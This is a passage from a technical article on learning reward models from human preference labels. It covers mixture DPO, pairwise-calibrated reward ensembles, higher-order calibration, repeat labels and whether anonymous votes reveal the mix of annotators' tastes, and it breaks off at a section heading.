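The strength is always positive and follows a log-normal or gamma distribution. Training on single labels adjusts this distribution together with the language model.

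If the strength β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, a reward gap of 1 gives choice probabilities of 0.62 and 0.88, for a vote share of 0.75. A fixed β of 1.11 would give the same share. At a gap of 4, however, the mixture gives 0.94 and the fixed β gives 0.99. Single labels can therefore provide evidence about whether β varies, because variation produces more minority votes at large reward gaps than a fixed β would. Careless labelling also produces extra minority votes at large gaps, and the model has no separate term for it.

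Because β is never negative, every reward function in the distribution ranks the responses in the same order. MixDPO can describe a population in which some people have stronger preferences than others, but not one containing groups with opposite preferences. It can fit an even split between a religious and a secular reply only by giving both the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent.

Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved overall performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. On the PRISM dataset, it also increased the average margin by which the model favoured people's chosen responses, with every demographic group weighted equally. Neither result measures how well the learned distribution matches the population's.

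### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues allow the reward functions to disagree about which response is better. Their ensemble consists of k reward functions r_1, …, r_k with weights α_1, …, α_k that add up to 1. Each function contributes its whole weight to the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's vote share for B is

q(x) = the sum of α_j over all j with r_j(B) > r_j(A)

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (q(x) − p(x))² over comparisons is at most ε. This is stricter than the usual calibration. For example, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly pairwise calibrated only if every comparison splits people evenly.

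A small ensemble can be quite accurate, however large the population. In the proof, k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. On a comparison with vote share p, the ensemble's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated. Ten functions can therefore keep the root-mean-square error to 0.16 or less, and a hundred can keep it to 0.05.

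For one prompt with m possible responses, an ensemble of m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions can always match the vote shares exactly. Ten responses therefore require at most 46 functions. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such an ensemble in polynomial time, even when every true vote share is known.

A calibrated ensemble might also contain an extreme reward function that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is loose. If the ensemble's typical error is 0.01, a developer can remove every function whose disagreement rate exceeds six times the lowest achievable rate plus 0.07, but the bound on the typical error rises to 0.21.

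### How the ensemble is built

Since an exact search is impractical, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model so that σ(r(B) − r(A)) is as close as possible, in squared error, to the observed fraction of annotators who chose B.
2. Calculate the ensemble's vote share q(x) on every training comparison and subtract it from the observed fraction.
3. Train another reward model to match these remaining errors, again using σ(r(B) − r(A)).
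4. Add it to the ensemble and readjust all the weights to minimise the squared error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble is large enough or stops improving on held-out data.

Suppose B is a brief reply that 70% of annotators chose over a detailed one. The first model scores the brief reply higher, so the ensemble's vote share is 1 and the remaining error is −0.3. The output of σ can't be negative, so the second model gets closest to −0.3 by scoring the detailed reply much higher, which puts its output near 0. Weighting the first model 0.7 and the second 0.3 then reproduces the 70/30 split.

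These fractions, known as soft labels, come from several annotators per comparison. Halpern and colleagues' theory doesn't require soft labels, although they say they need them. As with the Brier score, noise in the labels raises every ensemble's expected error by the same amount, so the best ensemble is the same whether each comparison has one label or ten. In the example, single labels would give a remaining error of 0 on seven comparisons in ten and −1 on the other three, which still averages −0.3.

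Having only one label per comparison makes each target much noisier, so the method depends on pooling across similar comparisons. Halpern and colleagues didn't test this case, and they removed comparisons with only one label from one of their datasets. They prove a bound on how far the measured error can stray from its expected value, whatever the number of labels per comparison, but it is too weak to settle whether single labels are enough. For four reward functions that are linear in 4,096-number embeddings, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible error, until the dataset has about 18 million comparisons.

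### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight reward models, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared the ensembles' calibration error on new prompts with the lowest error possible for a single reward function whose vote shares must be 0 or 1, which comes from always predicting the majority's choice. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to get below this error, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

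Beating the limit is a weak test on some of these datasets, because a constant forecast of 0.5 can beat it too. If a fraction m of annotators chose the majority's response, the best single function has a squared error of (1 − m)² and the constant forecast has an error of (m − 0.5)². The constant forecast's error is lower by 0.75 − m, so it does better when m is below 0.75. How it would compare on each dataset can therefore be estimated roughly from the average majority.

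| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Average majority | Error of constant 0.5, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit post summaries | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

On MultiPref, two reward functions that ranked every pair of responses in opposite orders would easily beat the limit without capturing anything about people's preferences. The results on the Reddit summaries are stronger evidence, because a constant forecast would do much worse than the limit there. PersonalLLM is the largest dataset, with 263,256 comparisons, but its "annotators" are ten reward models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict intermediate vote shares with a single reward function, so it would have been a more demanding baseline.

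Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models had learned different preferences. They generated 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and had every model in an ensemble rank them. The rankings differed noticeably, though least on the Reddit summaries. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, one model's top reply explained that interpretations vary widely, while another's was a single sentence saying that some people believe the stories and others see them as lessons. The replies differed more in tone and length than in outlook.

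### Two ensembles with the same vote shares

An ensemble can match the vote shares perfectly and still leave a developer unsure what to do. Suppose the grieving user could receive a secular reply, a religious reply or one that blends the two. The table shows two ensembles, each with two equally weighted reward functions.

| Ensemble | Ranking by the first function | Ranking by the second function |
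|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secular, blended, religious | Religious, blended, secular |
| 2 | Blended, secular, religious | Religious, secular, blended |

Both ensembles split evenly on every pair of replies. If the population does too, both are perfectly pairwise calibrated, and no number of anonymous labels on these pairs could distinguish them.

Suppose the developer can offer two replies and wants everyone to find their favourite. Under Ensemble 1, it should offer the secular and religious replies, and under Ensemble 2, the blended and religious ones. If the developer relies on Ensemble 1 and the population is like Ensemble 2, half the users won't see their favourite. If the developer can offer only one reply and wants to avoid giving anyone their last choice, it should offer the blended reply under Ensemble 1 and the secular one under Ensemble 2.

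Drawing a policy at random doesn't solve the problem. If each policy produces the reply its reward function ranks highest, Ensemble 1 never produces the blended reply and Ensemble 2 produces it half the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine how many people would rank each response first, and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets or pick the best of several responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for calibration in the usual sense. Accurate probabilities for how subsets of the responses are ordered don't guarantee accurate probabilities for the top choices, or vice versa.

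A mismatch can occur even with two responses, because a trained policy doesn't always produce the one with the higher reward. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from the original language model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce either response, the penalty has a weight of 0.5, and each reward function separates the responses by 1. Each policy then produces its preferred response with probability σ(1/0.5), or about 0.88. A 70/30 ensemble would produce the majority's response about 65% of the time.

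### When matching the vote shares is enough

The case for this approach is that a developer can check whether an ensemble is calibrated, but has no comparable way to check a taste distribution fitted to anonymous labels. Two independent labels per comparison, y₁ and y₂, are enough for an unbiased estimate of the calibration error. The average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) over many comparisons approaches the average of (q − p)² because the errors in the two labels are unrelated. A dataset with one label per comparison would therefore need a second annotator's label on only a random sample of comparisons.

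Vote shares are also enough for some decisions, including a judge's prediction of a random person's choice and several voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues list the Borda count, which is a response's average vote share against the other responses, and the Copeland rule, which compares how many other responses a response beats with how many it loses to. In the earlier population where 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the Borda counts are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.35 for C, so A wins.

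Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts if all pairs are equally common and each response can have any reward. *Differential Voting* (2026) gives other training losses whose best fit corresponds to different voting rules. A developer who only wants to apply one of these rules doesn't need an ensemble or the true taste distribution.

These rules may give poor results. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) repeats a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Under a rule based on vote shares, the assistant may leave out the grant, even though the few students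 who need the information would benefit greatly.

Under stronger assumptions, one comparison per person can also identify the response with the highest average utility. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove this for people whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They put everyone's weights on a common scale and assume the developer can ask about any combination of features. They also prove that one comparison per person can't determine how unequally a response's benefits are spread.

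The three replies to the grieving user illustrate the difference. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, every reply averages 1 point under both ensembles. But the blended reply gives everyone 1 point under Ensemble 1, while under Ensemble 2 it gives half of people 2 points and the other half 0.

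## Whether a vote share shows what kind of disagreement lies behind it

Even an accurate forecast of the vote share does not show why the votes are split. If a model correctly predicts an even split across a group of comparisons, people may be divided on every one, or they may agree on each while the model fails to predict which response they prefer. A split on a single comparison may arise because individuals' choices vary from one occasion to the next or because people hold stable, opposing preferences. One label per comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Labels from a second annotator show whether people disagree about individual comparisons, and repeat labels from the same annotator show whether that person's choice is stable.

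### Divided comparisons or unanimous ones

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts whether an injured bone needs a cast. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance for each X-ray in a large set. Every X-ray may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, half the labels are positive either way. With two independent opinions per X-ray, the doctors disagree on half the X-rays if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

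A reward model can predict an even split even when annotators agree on every comparison. Suppose half the users in a dataset ask for a short answer and half ask for detail, and annotators always choose the reply that follows the request. A model that ignores the request will predict an even split between short and detailed replies. That prediction is calibrated, but a model that used the request could predict every choice. If people were instead evenly split on each comparison, no model could predict a randomly chosen person's choice better than chance.

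Machine learning researchers call the unpredictability that remains on an individual comparison aleatoric uncertainty, and the part that comes from a model's inability to tell comparisons apart epistemic uncertainty. With m as the average vote share in a group of comparisons that receive the same forecast, the variance of a single label splits into these two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + Var(p(x))

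Single labels determine only the left-hand side. Two people's labels for the same comparison x differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), so half the average disagreement rate gives the first term on the right. If m is 0.5 and two annotators disagree on 30% of comparisons, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the variance of the vote share is 0.10.

### Higher-order calibration

An ordinary predictor outputs one vote share for each comparison. A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution over vote shares, such as "certainly 0.5" or "equally likely to be 0 or 1". Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the true vote shares of all the comparisons given the same distribution follow that distribution. The predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average within each group, whatever the true vote shares are.

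Nobody observes a true vote share directly, so they also define a version of higher-order calibration that a developer can check. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often k independent labels on a comparison will contain no Bs, one B, and so on up to k. First-order calibration is ordinary calibration. The gap between kth-order and full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

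A developer can upgrade an existing predictor without retraining it:

1. Sort comparisons into groups with similar forecasts.
2. Collect k labels, from different people, on a sample of comparisons from each group.
3. Calculate the fraction of B labels on each sampled comparison.
4. Use that collection of fractions as the forecast for every comparison in the group.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They trained an image classifier on ordinary single labels, then sorted the photographs into 100 groups by the category the classifier rated most likely and its confidence. They used half the photographs to calibrate the forecasts and the other half to test them. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and going beyond two labels clearly helped. This was partly because they measured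 uncertainty with Shannon entropy. Two labels are enough to estimate p(1 − p), but entropy is a more complicated function and requires more.

The photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, but people could easily identify them. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. The test illustrates how the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although naming an object in a photograph is a very different task from choosing between two replies.

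Sorting comparisons into groups requires choosing somewhat arbitrary boundaries. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adding a little random noise to the predictor's outputs. They fit smooth curves that predict the first label and the product of the two labels from those outputs. The product is 1 only if both annotators choose B, so its average is the average of p(x)², which gives the variance. Their estimate of the calibration error approaches the true value at a rate close to 1/√n for n pairs of labels, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Without groups, noise or some other form of smoothing, the estimate may never get closer to the true value.

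### What a second label adds to a beta distribution

Varying vote shares are commonly described with a beta distribution with mean m and concentration c. A high c means that vote shares cluster around m, and a low c means that most comparisons are close to unanimous in one direction or the other. Here the distribution describes differences between comparisons, whereas the earlier beta example described differences between annotators.

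For a comparison drawn at random, the probability that one label is B is m, whatever the value of c. With one label per comparison, the likelihood of the whole dataset is therefore

m^(number of Bs) × (1 − m)^(number of As)

The concentration c no longer appears. A neural network could output both m and c for every comparison, but training on single labels would not favor one value of c over another. Its value of c would come from its starting point, its architecture or a penalty in its training.

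With two labels from different people, the probability that they differ is

D = 2m(1 − m) × c/(c + 1)

This does depend on c. The following table uses a mean vote share of 0.7.

| Concentration c | Vote shares in the group | Single labels that are B | Pairs of labels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost all near 0 or 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | Mostly lopsided | 70% | 21% |
| 10 | Mostly between 0.45 and 0.90 | 70% | 38% |
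| Very large | All close to 0.7 | 70% | 42% |

Solving for c gives D/(2m(1 − m) − D), so second-annotator labels identify the concentration, though the estimate may still be poor. If c is 10 and the developer has 1,000 pairs of labels, sampling error alone could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 5 to 55, because the disagreement rate barely changes with c once c is large. With 10,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 8 to 14.

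Two labels determine only the mean and variance of the vote shares, and the rest of the distribution's shape comes from the beta assumption. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality still guarantees that at least three quarters of the vote shares lie within two standard deviations of the mean. For a mean of 0.7 and a concentration of 10, that range is 0.42 to 0.98.

### What more labels per comparison reveal

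More labels per comparison reveal more of the distribution's shape. Suppose that in one dataset, half the comparisons have a vote share of 0.3 for B and half have 0.7. In a second dataset, 80% have a vote share of 0.4 and 20% have 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so two annotators disagree 42% of the time in either dataset. Three labels per comparison can distinguish the datasets, but the difference is small, with all three labels being B on 18.5% of comparisons in the first and 19.7% in the second.

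In general, t labels per comparison identify the first t moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^t. They contain no information about later moments. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove this for a large collection of coins with unknown biases, each tossed t times. To estimate the average of p², they calculate what fraction of the pairs of tosses are both heads. If seven of ten annotators choose B, 21 of the 45 pairs of labels are both B, so that comparison contributes 0.47. Squaring the vote share would give 0.49, but this method overestimates p² on average because the vote share includes chance variation.

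They then find a distribution whose moments match the estimates. They measure its accuracy with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the estimated vote shares would have to shift to become the true ones. If every true vote share is 0.5, an estimate that puts them all at 0.45 has a distance of 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 has a distance of 0.5.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) instead choose the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. With N comparisons and t labels on each, the errors shrink as follows, apart from constant factors.

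| Method | Error when t is at most about log N | Error for larger t |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fractions | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| Matching moments | 1/t | Method becomes unreliable |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/t | 1/√(t log N) |

The maximum likelihood rate for larger t is proved only when t is much smaller than N. For raw fractions, adding comparisons can't replace adding labels to each comparison, because every fraction remains equally noisy. The other two methods use all the counts together to correct for that noise.

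With t labels per comparison, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited comparisons. With one label each, that limit is 0.25. A dataset of evenly split comparisons and one of unanimous comparisons are 0.5 apart and produce identical labels, so any estimate must be at least 0.25 away from one of them.

These results are more useful for showing what is possible than for ensuring accuracy. Tian and colleagues' guarantee includes a term of π/t, which for two labels is larger than the greatest possible error. Vinayak and colleagues note that many distributions may fit the counts equally well. A predictor can therefore do well on the labels it has and still be wrong about the vote shares. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) reports that, on a credit-risk task with known probabilities, one predictor had an error of 0.017 when forecasting pairs of labels but 0.144 against the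 distribution of true probabilities.

### Wavering, firm camps and people with no preference

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) for every comparison would not show what causes the split on any one of them. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much such estimates leave undetermined. Besides firm camps and wavering, they add a third possible explanation, that some people have no preference and choose only because the interface requires it.

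Let α(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn person has no preference when asked. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such a person tosses a fair coin if forced to choose. Given a vote share p, every combination of α and persistent disagreement v within these limits would produce the same labels:

0 ≤ α ≤ 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

0 ≤ v ≤ p(1 − p) − α/4

The upper limit on v depends on α because people waver when they have no preference. Someone who has no preference a fraction a of the time chooses B with probability between a/2 and 1 − a/2, so their own choices have a variance of at least a/4. That leaves less of the total variance, p(1 − p), for lasting differences between people.

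The proof that every combination within the limits is possible starts with an extreme population in which each person always prefers B, always prefers A or never has a preference. This population reaches the upper limit on v. Replacing some of its members with people who are identical to one another, while keeping p and α the same, lowers v by any desired amount.

On Saravanan and colleagues' scale of +1 and −1, persistent disagreement is τ = 4v and the average preference is μ = 2p − 1, so the upper limit on v becomes τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Their worked example has μ = 0.4, which is a vote share of 0.7, so α can range from 0 to 0.6 and τ from 0 to 0.84 − α. The four populations below are all at the edges of this region.

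| Population | α | v | Two people choose differently | One person changes their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing B 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always choose B and 30% always choose A | 0 | 0.21 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer B and 60% never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.06 | 42% | 30% |
| Everyone prefers B 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0.6 | 0 | 42% | 42% |

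No test based on anonymous labels can reliably tell any two of these populations apart. If a developer should personalise for one of them and average the choices for another, the developer cannot use the labels to decide which to do. The value of v can also be positive without opposing camps, as in the third population, where nobody prefers A.

People with no preference may not choose as if flipping a fair coin, and may instead favour the first reply or the longer one. Suppose 30% of people prefer A and the other 70% have no preference but always pick the longer reply, which happens to be B. The vote share for B is 0.7, although nobody prefers it. Showing the replies in random order corrects for a habit of choosing the first one, but not the longer one.

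### Repeat labels and an option to abstain

Repeat labels identify persistent disagreement. Two different people, drawn at random, choose differently with probability

D_diff = 2p(1 − p)

If one person answers twice, and each answer is an independent draw from the same probability p_h, the two answers differ with probability 2p_h(1 − p_h). The average of p_h² over the population is p² + v, so the average over people is

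D_same = 2p − 2(p² + v) = 2p(1 − p) − 2v

Subtracting one from the other gives

D_diff − D_same = 2v(x)

Saravanan and colleagues write this difference as τ/2. For the third population in the table, the difference is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, and v is 0.06.

Repeat labels can't distinguish wavering from a lack of preference. In the table, the first and last populations have the same rates of disagreement in both columns. An option to abstain would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population would use it and people in the last would use it 60% of the time. But that option alone doesn't reveal persistent disagreement, because both populations with an α of 0.6 would produce 60% abstentions and 40% choices of B. A developer who wants to know p, v and α needs both repeat labels and an option to abstain.

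If each person has two chances to abstain, their answers show whether the same people abstain both times. But if there is only one abstain button, people who find two replies equally good and people who can't compare them will both press it, so telling them apart requires separate options.

Abstentions may be common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of ChatGPT-style replies to their own past queries. One reply in each pair was written with access to personal information about the person, and the other without. Participants rated the two replies "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences.

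### Combining the two kinds of extra label

For a group of comparisons with the same forecast, we can split the variance of a single label into three parts using both second-annotator labels and repeat labels. Suppose the average vote share is 0.5 and the rates of disagreement are as follows.

| Two labels from | Rate of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Different people on different comparisons | 50% |
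| Different people on the same comparison | 40% |
| The same person on the same comparison | 25% |

The variance of the vote share across comparisons is half of the drop from 50% to 40%, or 0.05. The average persistent disagreement is half of the drop from 40% to 25%, or 0.075. Wavering is half of the remaining 25%, or 0.125. The three add up to 0.25, the variance of a single label. Single labels provide only the top row of the table.

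A random sample of comparisons, with only a few labels each, is enough to estimate these averages. Estimating v for a single comparison is harder, because many people have to judge it twice. Even exact values of v for every comparison wouldn't show which tastes occur together in the same people.

### Whether people answer afresh the second time

The formula for v requires a person's two answers to be independent, with the same probability of choosing B each time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that met these conditions. Real annotators can violate them in several ways, some of which make the estimate of v too high and others too low.

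Memory makes people look too consistent. Suppose everyone is undecided and chooses B half the time, but 40% of the second answers repeat the first from memory. People will then change their choice 30% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula will give a v of 0.10 when the true value is 0. A longer gap between the two answers reduces this problem, but it also gives people more time to change their minds, which the formula counts as wavering.

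*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a rare direct test with language model replies. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before 68% of the time.

| Original preference | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
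| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If every change was a full reversal, people who choose their favoured reply 80% of the time would produce a rate of 68%. That would limit persistent disagreement, because two random people can't differ more than half the time on average. The average v could then be at most (0.50 − 0.32)/2 = 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for two equal and perfectly firm camps. But some people may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Each participant also judged replies to their own queries, so nobody else labeled the same pairs and D_diff can't be estimated from this study. Using D_diff from another dataset wouldn't work either. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, more often than these participants agreed with themselves, so using their figure would make v negative.

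Annotators' consistency with themselves appears to vary a great deal with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests lasting differences between people, although a one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale.

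Ghafouri and colleagues found much less consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request that used different technical terms. Because these weren't exact repeats, part of the inconsistency may be a predictable response to wording. A person who always reacts the same way to certain words would seem consistent if they rated the identical prompt twice.

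Inconsistency also does not necessarily average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But these results suggest that a developer who discards unstable answers may also change the vote share.

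Changes between two sessions can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed. The labels followed a similar sequence in both sessions, shifted by one step, so they weren't independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities.

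If several annotators' judgements change in the same way between sessions, the formula can give an impossible answer. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective texts were, then scored the same texts again later. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Perhaps both had come to understand the task in a similar way. A fairer comparison would take D_diff from different people in different sessions, so that any shared change affected both rates of disagreement.

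Fatigue and stress could produce shared changes of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain may alter which replies annotators prefer, and that people who work under the same conditions may shift together. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but haven't measured the effect. If annotators labeled the same comparisons in two sessions, the effect would look like wavering if the strain was present in only one session, and like a stable preference if it lasted through both.

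An annotator who always picks the first reply will appear perfectly consistent if a comparison is repeated with the replies in the same order, but will change their choice every time if the order is reversed. Reversing the order for a random half of the repeats reveals this habit, because the rate of disagreement will differ between the two halves.

Finally, repeat labels can't separate carelessness from a genuine lack of conviction. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who pays full attention to a fraction η of comparisons and guesses on the rest. Even with full attention, the annotator has a probability δ of choosing the second label at random. The two labels then match with probability

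1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

An annotator who matches their own labels 80% of the time might guess carelessly on 40% of comparisons and be certain about the others (η = 0.6, δ = 0). Or they might read everything carefully and still be unsure on many comparisons (η = 1, δ = 0.4). A developer would need other evidence, such as answers to golden questions, to tell carelessness from uncertainty.

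## Whether anonymous choices reveal the mix of tastes

In a dataset of anonymous labels, vote shares on related comparisons constrain one another. If 70% of people prefer response a to b and 70% prefer b to c, at least 40% must rank the three in the order a, b, c. But even with only three responses, these constraints are not enough to determine what share of people holds each ranking.

### Three responses and six rankings

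As the two ensembles of replies to the grieving user showed, a population split evenly between the rankings abc and cba and one split evenly between bac and cab both divide equally on every pair, but they have different favourites. Many other populations would produce the same labels. People who prefer a to b have the rankings abc, acb or cab, and people who prefer a to c have abc, acb or bac. If each group is half the population, cab and its reverse, bac, must be equally common. The same reasoning shows that every ranking must be as common as its reverse. This is the only constraint that even splits impose, so the share of people whose favourite is a could be anything from 0 to 50%.

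As the number of responses grows, vote shares quickly fall further short of what a developer wants to know. Five responses have 120 possible rankings, so describing the population takes 119 independent numbers, but there are only ten vote shares, one for each pair.

### Opposite tastes cancel out

A person's ranking can take any form, but if their reward depends on only a few features, their choices on different comparisons are related. Chidambaram and colleagues examine whether this helps reveal the mix of tastes. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and warmth, with a list of weights β. If d lists B's features minus A's, the person's reward gap is β·d, the sum of each weight times the corresponding difference.

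Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, so that one half likes exactly what the other dislikes. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the vote share is

0.5σ(β·d) + 0.5σ(−β·d) = 0.5

The choice probabilities no longer depend on the weights. A population split evenly over brevity would divide evenly on every possible comparison, and so would one split evenly over religion or one that chose by coin toss.

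Chidambaram and colleagues illustrated this with simulated users who chose between phrases from a personality test, such as "act wild and crazy". Each user had weights for five personality traits and made a single choice. Thirty per cent had one set of weights, another 30% had the exact opposite, and the other 40% had unrelated weights. Because the opposite types cancelled out, the dataset looked as if 60% of the users had chosen at random. The table shows how often the trained models predicted each type's choices correctly.

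| Method | One type (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Unrelated type (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, which looks for hidden types | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Separate models, with types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

For the two opposed groups, searching for hidden types was little better than guessing. The models in the last row also had plenty of data, so not all of their advantage came from knowing the types.

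The cancellation has a general cause. Let f(β) be the density of people with weights β, and let s(z) = σ(z) − 1/2. The function s is odd, which means that s(−z) = −s(z). Grouping each β with its opposite gives

p(x) − 1/2 = ∫ s(β·d) [f(β) − f(−β)] dβ

where the integral includes one member of each opposite pair. The density affects the vote share only through the difference f(β) − f(−β). Adding equal numbers of people at β and −β, and removing the same number from another opposite pair, changes nothing. The same argument applies to people who never waver, or to any rule that treats A and B symmetrically.

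For example, suppose each person either likes brevity, likes detail just as strongly, or has no preference and tosses a coin. In all three populations below, the share who like brevity is 40 percentage points higher than the share who like detail.

| Like brevity | Like detail | Don't care |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% |

If someone who likes brevity chooses a particular brief reply 90% of the time, that reply gets 66% of the votes in each of the three populations. Changing the difference in length between the replies changes that share by the same amount in all three. Saravanan and colleagues found a similar range of explanations for a single comparison, but here the ambiguity remains even with an unlimited variety of comparisons.

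### When everyone shares one preference

Economists ran into this problem when studying what consumers buy. In a random coefficients model, each consumer has personal weights β on features such as price and quality, and the researcher wants to know the density f of those weights across consumers. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, split f into an odd part, (f(β) − f(−β))/2, and an even part, (f(β) + f(−β))/2, and show that choices between two options can reveal only the odd part.

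There is a way out if all consumers agree on the direction of one preference. Nobody likes paying more, for instance, so if one person has weights β, nobody has weights −β. One of f(β) and f(−β) is then always zero, and the difference between them is enough to recover the whole density:

f(β) = f(β) − f(−β) where this difference is positive, and 0 elsewhere

Gautier and Kitamura credit the condition to work by Ichimura and Thompson in 1998.

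For language model responses, accuracy might play the role of price. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, half of people give brevity a weight of 2, and the other half give it −2. If two replies are equally accurate, the briefer one gets 50% of the votes, which doesn't show that people are divided. If one reply is both one unit briefer and one unit more accurate, its reward advantage is 3 for one half and −1 for the other, so it gets 61% of the votes. It would get 73% if nobody cared about brevity. The disagreement over brevity has weakened the effect of accuracy, and comparisons with other combinations of the two can show how tastes for brevity are spread.

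The assumption can be tested. If nobody has the opposite of anyone else's tastes, the positive differences f(β) − f(−β) must add up to 1. In the three populations above, they add up to only 0.4. But careless labeling can also bring the total below 1. If 20% of labels are coin tosses, the total is 0.8, even if every careful annotator values accuracy.

Gautier and Kitamura's method also requires features that vary continuously and without limit, which rules out yes-or-no features such as whether a reply mentions religion. People's tastes must be unrelated to the comparisons they see. Very small errors in the vote shares can cause large errors in the estimated density, so the researchers have to smooth the estimate.

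If there are only a few types of annotator, a shared preference isn't strictly necessary. The formula works whenever no type has an exact opposite in the population, and exact opposites would be unlikely if types differ in many ways. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves a related result for models of people's rankings. Mixtures of two or more types are not identifiable in general, but a mixture of two types is identifiable for almost all parameter values under a condition on the features.

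Nearly opposite tastes are still a problem in practice. If half of people have a reward gap of 2 on one kind of comparison and the other half have a gap of −1.9, the vote share is 50.5%. It would take about 34,000 labels on such comparisons just to show that the split isn't exactly even. A continuous range of tastes makes this worse, because a bell-shaped distribution centred near zero has people at both β and −β for almost every β.

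### Why the average reward is out of reach

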